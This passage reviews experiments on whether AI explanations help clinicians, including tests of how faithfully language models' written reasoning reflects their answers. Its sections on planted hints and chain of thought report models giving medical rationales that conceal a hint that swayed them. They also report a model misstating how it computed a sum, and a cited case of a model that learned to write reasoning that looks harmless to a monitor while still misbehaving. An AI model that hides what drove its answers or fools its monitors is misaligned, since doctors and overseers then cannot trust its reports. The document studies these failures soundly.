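A larger experiment did find a significant benefit from explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation, which named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and outlined them on the image.

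Average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, declined for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Each dermatologist saw eight melanomas and eight moles, so one more correct image raises balanced accuracy by 6.25 percentage points, and the average gain equals a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Even an effect this small can matter in melanoma diagnosis. An earlier experiment by the same group found an improvement that was not significant. The newer system had a more accurate classifier and showed only its most confident explanation, which may have made the display easier to use.

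The main weakness is that every dermatologist saw the explained version second, so practice or memory could have contributed to the results. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though their evidence comes from radiology. Including a control group that saw the plain AI twice would have tested this more directly. The experiment also had no stage without AI, so it can't show how dermatologists perform with either version compared with working alone.

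If the explanations helped, the reason is unclear. The network produces the diagnosis and the skin features as separate outputs, and it doesn't calculate the diagnosis from the features. An outlined feature may therefore have had little influence on the AI's diagnosis. Seeing it outlined could still help a dermatologist who had overlooked it, just as a colleague's remark about the lesion would. The explanation would then have provided useful information about the skin even if it didn't accurately show how the model reached its diagnosis.

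*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) provides an even clearer example, because no model was involved. 223 doctors reviewed chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared this advice and drawn arrows pointing to the evidence. Each doctor saw the arrows in half of the cases. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

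The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66% among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often read X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not significant. This suggests that non-specialists have more to gain, but a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and the statistical model had no term for testing that difference. Radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve, and in the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them too.

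The advice was correct in every case, and the researchers scored doctors as accurate when they agreed with it. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease or made the advice more convincing, and either would produce the same score. Gaube and colleagues chose this design to test an ideal scenario, and they warn that doctors in their previous study often failed to reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same limitation because it also used only cases with correct advice.

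### Explanations that added little to the advice

Other experiments found that the AI's answer influenced doctors but the explanation made little further difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant.

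Treatment decisions are harder to score, because there may be no agreed right answer. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) instead measured how far advice shifted a prescription. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the doses doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

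The AI's recommendation without an explanation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the clinical data. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor shift was the same with and without an explanation. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, which is a reason not to use such ratings as evidence that explanations affect decisions.

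The explanation may be part of the reason. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each. The explanation listed the five features in which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed why the AI had put the patient in that group, but a doctor deciding on a dose would want to know why the group should receive that dose. Some participants said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the plain recommendation might already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion.

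### When the advice is wrong

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, varied both the advice and the explanation. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The researchers made up the AI's recommendations, two-thirds of them correct, and combined them with four kinds of explanation:

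| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The placebo, which used ICD-9 codes (standard labels for diagnoses), was meant to separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. Incorrect advice with the feature list lowered this average significantly, to 0.262.

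The paper concludes that explanations did not solve the problem of over-reliance and could make it worse. The first claim is well supported. The second is less certain, because the paper reports no significant difference between the scores of clinicians given incorrect advice with the feature list (0.262) and with no explanation (0.298). Clinicians who saw the feature list scored highest when the advice was correct and lowest when it was incorrect. This pattern would be expected if the list made any advice more persuasive, but the differences could be due to chance.

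Under-reliance lowered clinicians' scores here too. They averaged 0.356 with the simulated AI's advice, while the AI alone would have scored 0.667. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Someone who ignores nearly all of a model's advice will also avoid most of its bad advice, so avoiding it is weak evidence of good judgment.

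An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice only if the doctor pays attention to it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. After they chose doses, a screen showed a recommendation, either safe or unsafe, with four explanations beside it, and they could then change the doses.

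Unsafe advice attracted more attention, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen, compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), another simulation study, also found more attention to unsafe advice but no difference in attention to explanations. Its doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they didn't stop every unsafe one. Doctors can evidently recognise some bad advice from what they know about the patient, without learning anything about the model.

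### Shuffled explanations

Most of these experiments compare clinicians' decisions with and without an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the explanation is nonsense. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation lists the ten most important items, using a method related to SHAP that assigns importance to pairs of features as well as single ones.

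The first version often contradicted medical knowledge, so the team added constraints that penalise implausible attributions. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3 the day before, and their blood glucose had risen after lunch. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. After the change, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

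The constraints applied only to the explanation, so the credit changed sign while the insulin model stayed the same. Across 40 cases, the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but the explanations may have become less faithful to the model. If the model really did respond to the glucose reading in the wrong direction, the original explanation would have shown the doctor the fault, and the constrained one would hide it.

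Eight doctors then chose doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they decided alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's recommendation and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The overall improvement was significant, but the additional improvement with the explanation was not. Junior doctors accounted for most of the gain. Senior doctors' accuracy changed little, though both groups became more confident.

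For ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the credits among the features without telling the doctors. Experts checked that the resulting explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. So the content of an explanation can affect decisions, not just its presence.

This evidence is useful, but it comes from only eight doctors and ten cases. The study's measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so part of the decline may reflect lower confidence. Being less confident would be a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation, even if the recommended dose was good.

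### Why the results differ

Expertise is the most popular reason given for why explanations help some clinicians more than others. It fits the non-specialists who benefited from arrows and the junior doctors who benefited from insulin explanations. But experience did not predict who gained from explanations among the dermatologists or the sonographers. Inexperienced doctors may often gain more because they have more mistakes to correct. They may also be less able to reject a bad explanation because they know less, which would account for the junior doctors' trouble with the shuffled credits.

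Whether the model is right matters more. Suppose a clinician and a model disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on 15 of those 20. A clinician who switches to the model's answer in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, corrects 6 errors and introduces 2. If a persuasive explanation raises that rate to 60%, the clinician corrects 9 errors and introduces 3. The net gain rises from 4 correct answers to 6, so accuracy increases by 2 percentage points.

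That is nearly as large as the improvement in the dermatology study, even though the explanation gave no help in telling good advice from bad. If the model had been right on only 5 of the 20, the same explanation would have lowered accuracy by 2 points. An experiment will therefore tend to favour any explanation that persuades people to follow the model's advice if the model is accurate, and any that discourages them if it is poor.

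A better sign is an explanation that makes clinicians follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. There are hints of this in two studies. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without. When it was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without. The uncertainty is large, and the paper calls for a bigger study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, cites a clinician study in which explanations improved the combined rate of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also associates that study, along with two others, with over-reliance or related biases, so even a net improvement can include misplaced trust.

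The form of the explanation probably also matters. The more favourable results come from explanations that point to something a clinician can check in the patient, such as a named skin feature or an arrow to an opacity. The weaker results come largely from explanations such as coloured bones, unfamiliar prototypes or similarity to a group average, which leave the reader to work out what the model was doing. The tasks and clinicians differed between studies, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the systematic review's strongest direct comparison of methods, counterfactuals beat LIME and another scoring method on understanding and trust, but the 118 participants were not experts.

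### What the experiments varied

Most of these experiments did not vary how faithful the explanation was to the model.

| Experiment | Source of the explanation | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat maps of the models' predictions | Presence of the explanation; standard or biased model |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Prototypes that the model uses in its own calculation | Presence of the advice and of the explanation |
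| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma | Skin features from a separate output of the network | Presence of the explanation |
| Gaube and colleagues | Arrows drawn by a radiologist | Presence of the explanation; AI or human label |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 86 doctors | Features that place the patient in the model's group | Presence of the explanation; source of the advice |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Texts prepared for a simulated AI | Presence and type of explanation; correctness of the advice |
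| Nagendran and colleagues, 19 doctors | Displays prepared for a fictional AI | Safety of the advice |
| He and colleagues | Credits constrained to fit medical knowledge | Presence of the explanation; original or shuffled credits |

Three of the eight experiments had no working model behind the advice, so their explanations could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. Only the insulin study made a real model's explanation unfaithful while leaving the advice unchanged. But it did this by shuffling the credits, which also made them medically false, and the doctors could have been reacting to either problem. To test the effect of faithfulness alone, researchers would need to compare two explanations that are equally true about the patient, only one of which describes what the model used.

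Clinicians might well perform the same with both. Suppose a model detects pneumonia from the marker on the film, but its explanation correctly outlines an opacity. A doctor who sees the outline may make the right diagnosis because of it, and would score well in an experiment like the one with arrows. The harm would come later, when the doctor trusted the same model on an X-ray with a misleading marker and no clear opacity. An experiment with few cases and an accurate model would probably miss this.

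Accuracy also doesn't show how a clinician understood an explanation. A clinician can reach the right diagnosis by ignoring the explanation, or by luck after misreading it. Eye tracking adds some information. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues for using it because a final decision doesn't show whether the user went back to check the image. But a long look may mean interest, doubt or confusion. In the melanoma study, dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, both with and without explanations, but eye tracking could not show why.

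A more direct method is to test simulatability, which is whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do. These experiments mainly measured diagnoses, doses and gaze instead. In the respiratory failure experiment, the researchers could have asked clinicians whether the model's pneumonia rating would fall if the patient were 50 instead of 85. A clinician who used the coloured bones to answer yes would have understood the heat map, whatever diagnosis they then made.

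## Written explanations from language models

A heat map can't show whether the model responded to an opacity in the lung or to the rib in front of it. Large language models, which can often analyse images as well as generate text, readily supply a diagnosis with a written explanation, such as "There is a hazy opacity at the base of the left lung, consistent with pneumonia." This sentence describes the patient, and a radiologist who takes it to mean that the opacity led the model to its diagnosis is assuming that it also describes the model.

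### How the text arises

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, computing each from the patient's data and all the text so far. It can write its explanation before or after its answer.

An explanation written after a model has chosen its answer cannot have contributed to that answer. In the chest X-ray model in the study by Kayser and colleagues, one part of the network picks a finding, such as pneumonia, and another part then writes a sentence based on the image and the chosen finding. The second part learned to write from radiology reports, so it produces what radiologists tend to write about that finding. If the metal marker at the edge of the film had led the model to choose pneumonia, the sentence would probably still mention an opacity, because radiologists don't cite markers as evidence of pneumonia.

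A chain of thought is a series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. The model then has both the question and the steps as input, so the steps can influence the answer, but the model can also compute the answer from the question alone. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect a mismatch between the written steps and the computation that produces the answer. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a text can follow only one line of reasoning. Several of those computations may also lead to the same answer, so that deleting a written step doesn't change it.

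In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Measurements inside the network showed that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Medical researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning doesn't match what it computed. Barez and colleagues used a language model and some manual checks to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model had computed.

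### Planted hints

Researchers can test a written explanation by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong.

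| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

A model's acceptance of a flat statement from the user is not very surprising, but someone reading only the explanation would usually find a medical case for the wrong answer and no sign of the hint. Claude was more open about the hint, but this did not make it more resistant, so its openness helps only if the reader notices the admission and acts on it. Afolabi and colleagues searched the explanations for set phrases and may have missed some subtle mentions.

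*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged a hint reached 84% for QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, but was only 20–30% for GPT-4o. The average rate fell below 10% when the hint was a previous answer attributed to the model itself, or was hidden in the structure of the prompt.

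Not every planted cue changes a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, a trick that had misled language models in 2023. These newer models wrongly chose B in only 1–2% of cases. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, but it had hardly any influence on their answers.

### Removing a detail about the patient

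A doctor's prompt won't normally contain a line announcing the answer, so it is also worth testing the ordinary details of a case. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, took 30 MedQA questions about imaginary patients and had GPT-4o remove one detail at a time, such as a symptom or a test result. They collected 50 responses to each version and compared two quantities:

- The effect of a detail is D(P′ ‖ P), where P is the model's distribution of answers to the original question and P′ is the distribution after removal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.
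- The implied effect is the share of explanations that present the detail as having influenced the answer.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across the details of a question, between how much each detail matters to the model's answer and how often the model's explanations cite it. The average was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models (the interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59), but all three estimates are far below 1.

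One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, refuses hospital meals and insists that she is fat. It asks for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They almost always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). A doctor would find these explanations sensible but would be wrong about what the answer depended on.

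Removing a detail also changes the wording, which can affect the answer by itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that harmless paraphrases of medical questions flipped a model's answers nearly as often as changing the patient's gender did. A test that changes a patient detail therefore needs a paraphrased version for comparison. Fifty responses to the same wording cannot replace that comparison, because they show only how much the answers vary by chance.

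*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) reports that a model can use a patient's race without saying so in its explanation. Doctors would especially want to know about this kind of influence. One test is to change the patient's race in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but a changed answer is good evidence that the model used race only if rewording the prompt alone has a smaller effect.

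Afolabi and colleagues tried another version of the removal test. They required each step of a model's reasoning to quote a phrase from the question, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. The researchers interpret these results as likely evidence that the models constructed their reasons after choosing an answer.

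That interpretation is weaker than it sounds. ChatGPT-5 began with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so even a large share of the wrong answers is only a few. Its overall accuracy fell by 2 points after the removals, so more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair, pale skin and unusual white blood cells, and a doctor who had used all four clues would probably still recognise the syndrome without the hair. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds that the study was small and limited to multiple choice.

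### Editing the model's reasoning

While the tests described so far change the question, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed the model's reasoning. They had two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, reason about radiology images, then edited one clinical detail in the text, such as changing "right" to "left" or "present" to "absent". The model then had to continue from the edited text as if it were its own. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change to match the edit.

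It did so in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%, so the result depends on how the text is presented. The models were least reliable at following edits that swapped left and right, and confusing the two can be a serious error in radiology.

These results are evidence that a chain of thought can affect a model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports something similar for non-medical questions with planted hints. In several of its tests, the reasoning affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. Suppose a hint favours option B, the model writes a medical argument for B, and it then chooses B because of that argument. The written steps led to the answer, but they leave out the hint that led the model to argue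 for B. Calling such a text "unfaithful" without qualification overstates the problem, but a doctor would still need to know about the hint.

An incomplete explanation can still help people predict what the model will do with another case. Most experiments with clinicians have skipped this test of understanding. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves do help with such predictions. It also reports a clear failure, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned over $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason, but reversed its prediction when the person's race and marital status changed and the occupation did not.

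*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 MedQA questions and found that they can answer consistently and agree with one another even when their reasoning was constructed after the answer. A doctor who asks the question again or consults several models may therefore fail to detect unreliable reasoning.

### Text and heat maps on the same X-rays

Kayser and colleagues studied what clinicians do with the text, which none of these tests measured. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. For each X-ray, they judged whether the finding was present. The participants believed they were using four different models, but the same classifier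 made all the suggestions, 70% of which were correct.

Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. Text seems to have made people more willing to agree with the advice in general. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

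Participants nevertheless liked text best. Its average rank was 1.85 out of 4, ahead of the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median and combined this rating with whether the advice was right:

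| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: mistakes in the explanation can alert the reader to the wrong advice | Misleading: true statements make the wrong advice more credible |
| **Right advice** | Confusing: mistakes in the explanation can put the reader off good advice | Convincing: true statements support good advice |

An accurate description of an image can mislead readers when the AI's diagnosis is wrong, because they may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis. In the paper's example, the AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung) and gives an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. Suppose such an explanation says that both lungs contain hazy opacities, consistent with haemorrhage. The reader looks, finds the opacities and feels that the diagnosis has been confirmed. But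 pneumonia and fluid in the lungs can cause similar opacities. If 80% of patients with haemorrhage and 80% of patients with pneumonia have them, finding them doesn't favour either diagnosis over the other.

In this situation, participants who saw text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants who saw text tended to agree anyway, so their accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps alone.

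The combination of text and heat map did best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, with accuracy 7.1 points above text alone. This may be because the reader can compare the two and notice an error when, for example, the text describes the base of the left lung but the colour lies over the right shoulder. The combination does not protect the reader in the misleading case, where the text and the map may both indicate a real abnormality.

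### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image, and typed their diagnoses in their own words. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step rationale leading to one diagnosis.

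Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those with the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians recognise when the model is wrong.

Some of the step-by-step format's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the top entry when it gave a list. The extra correct case out of 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the step-by-step and plain formats. When the researchers looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, the step-by-step rationale had no significant advantage. An analysis that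 kept all the cases and adjusted for correctness still favoured it, so it remains unclear whether the format itself helped.

The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 are more revealing:

| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
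| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When every diagnosis the model suggested was wrong, 80.0% of radiologists followed the ranked list, 30.4% followed the step-by-step rationale, and 30.6% followed the plain diagnosis. The rationale was no better than a plain diagnosis at helping radiologists reject a mistake. The list was much worse, perhaps because seeing five named options made radiologists think the answer must be among them.

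Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had checked the explanation closely, its errors should have made them more hesitant. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the explanation.

These percentages are based on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in four of the 20 cases with the step-by-step format and in seven with the list. The cases it got wrong with the list may also have been harder for radiologists. A matching diagnosis doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the advice, since both could have made the same mistake independently.

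### Comparing the two experiments

Kayser and colleagues found that text explanations increased agreement with wrong advice, but radiologists in the other experiment rejected wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step rationale as with a plain diagnosis. The radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, could draw on more knowledge of their own than the students and non-specialists in the X-ray study. They also had to produce a diagnosis, whereas the X-ray study's participants only had to agree or disagree with one.

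The texts also differed. One model wrote short statements in the style of a radiology report to support a finding it had already chosen. GPT-4 wrote almost 190 words of reasoning, which gave an expert more to disagree with. Kayser and colleagues test the effect of text on readers more cleanly, because they kept the advice the same in every condition. Spitzer and colleagues' study is closer to how physicians now use language models, but the quality of its advice varied with the format.

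Other evidence suggests that adding support, such as a citation, can make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%), but those who had been right resisted incorrect advice less often (35%, down from 92%).

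Newer models will probably change how often explanations help or mislead doctors. GPT-4 was already a generation behind the models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, and the X-ray model was a small research system. As models make fewer mistakes, persuasive explanations will more often convince doctors of something true, so average accuracy should rise. The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch if the writing is better and doctors have got used to agreeing. Doctors don't automatically become more accurate when the model does, though. In a randomised trial reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

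It is less clear whether newer models' explanations will be more faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a test outside medicine in which DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason at length, mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the related model DeepSeek-V3. They also cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitoring system. The model learned to write such reasoning but continued to misbehave. Training medical models to write rationales that doctors approve of could similarly make the rationales more plausible without making them more faithful.

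### An argument to check or a report on the model

Neither experiment measured whether the explanations were faithful, but this doesn't matter for checking a diagnosis. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that an unfaithful rationale can still be useful. For example, a model might reach the right diagnosis by copying it from similar training cases and then justify it with textbook knowledge. The doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient, and if it is correct, it supports the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached it.

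Used this way, the rationale is a medical argument, and the doctor can judge it like an argument from a colleague or a journal. The haemorrhage example shows that, besides confirming that each sentence is true, the doctor must ask whether the findings distinguish this diagnosis from the alternatives and whether the text has left out evidence against it. Checking takes time, which reduces the benefit of the AI. Participants in the X-ray study spent an average of 42.8 seconds on each image with a text explanation and 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

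A doctor may instead treat the rationale as a report of what the model did. An accurate report would be valuable because it could show whether the model relied on the patient's race, a marker on the film or something the doctor had typed. But the doctor can't verify the report using medical knowledge, and would need to change the suspected influence and run the model again, as the researchers did.

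The difference matters most when a doctor uses the model for a second opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely and asks the model without mentioning that suspicion. If the model is right 86% of the time, as Claude was without hints, it will agree with a correct suspicion 86% of the time and with an incorrect one at most 14% of the time. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds by at least 6 and raises the probability to about 86%.

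Now suppose the doctor includes the suspicion in the prompt, and the model treats it like the planted hints. Claude chose the hinted answer 100% of the time when it was correct and 80% when it was wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.25, and the probability rises to about 56%. The rationale could be identical and medically sound in both cases, so the doctor could not tell from reading it which figure to use. A tentative suspicion is less forceful than a line stating the correct answer, so the figure for a typical prompt probably lies between the two.

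## What clinicians say about explanations in interviews and surveys

Interviews and think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they use a system, give better evidence of how doctors understand an explanation than diagnostic accuracy, which shows little about it. Surveys mostly record what clinicians like.

### What clinicians ask for

The intensive care and emergency clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (2019) saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Four of them asked for "the variables that have derived the decision of the model". All the clinicians wanted a sense of when the model was working, though they did not expect it to be perfect. By "working", they meant that its output fitted their expectations and the patient in front of them.

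The things clinicians want from explanations can conflict. A doctor justifying a decision to a colleague needs a medically sound reason. An accurate list of what influenced the model's output might include the make of scanner, which would not justify the decision but would be very useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

Clinicians seem to put clinical plausibility ahead of model interpretability when the two conflict. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a project with 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers stressed interpretability and the clinicians wanted plausibility, so the two groups differed over how useful SHAP was. In another study it covers, physicians ranked the features they thought most important for a sepsis prediction before they saw a LIME explanation. They agreed with the model in 87% of cases, but LIME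 matched at least two of their features in only 69%, so they evidently sometimes agreed with a prediction without sharing the reasons LIME gave for it.

Clinicians also want explanations they can read quickly. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) cites interviews by Röber, Goedhart and Birbil in which clinicians favoured feature-importance scores because they could pick out the main factors at a glance, without knowing how SHAP or LIME works. But what a SHAP value means depends on how SHAP works, so a clinician who doesn't know the method may misunderstand what the score measures.

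### How clinicians read explanations

Readers may see different things in the area that a heat map highlights. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas an AI had marked as relevant on lung CT scans. They agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas. If each radiologist had assumed that the AI was responding to what they saw there, most of their assumptions would have contradicted one another.

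The radiologists were describing the areas, not guessing what the AI had used. They might also have disagreed about areas that a colleague had circled. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement was due to the AI's choices.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) recorded in more detail how clinicians read explanations. Five psychologists took part, all from the nine-person screening team of a Danish online clinic. The model predicts whether an applicant is best suited to treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia. It is close to being inherently interpretable because it adds weighted questionnaire answers into scores and combines these with background details in a simple formula. One chart shows the probability of each treatment, and two others list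 the features for and against a prediction. The psychologists thought aloud as they worked through four invented patients.

One of these patients had low scores on every questionnaire but had ticked a box reporting a phobia. Several psychologists overlooked the box until the model's output drew their attention to it. One said, "So, they answered yes. Oh, didn't see that." Like the radiologist's arrows in the X-ray experiment, the explanation pointed to a fact about the patient that anyone could check.

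The psychologists had less basis for their conclusions about the model. One decided that it "thinks the same way as a Screener does", though not like a clinician. Another worried that colleagues sometimes give too much weight to one high score, but didn't worry that the algorithm would. Charts for four patients can't show that the algorithm avoids this error. The model learned from treatment choices made by the clinic's own psychologists, so if they overweighted a score, the model may well do the same.

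Participants trusted the AI more when they agreed with it. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The problem with judging a model by its plausibility is that the clinician and the model can both be wrong.

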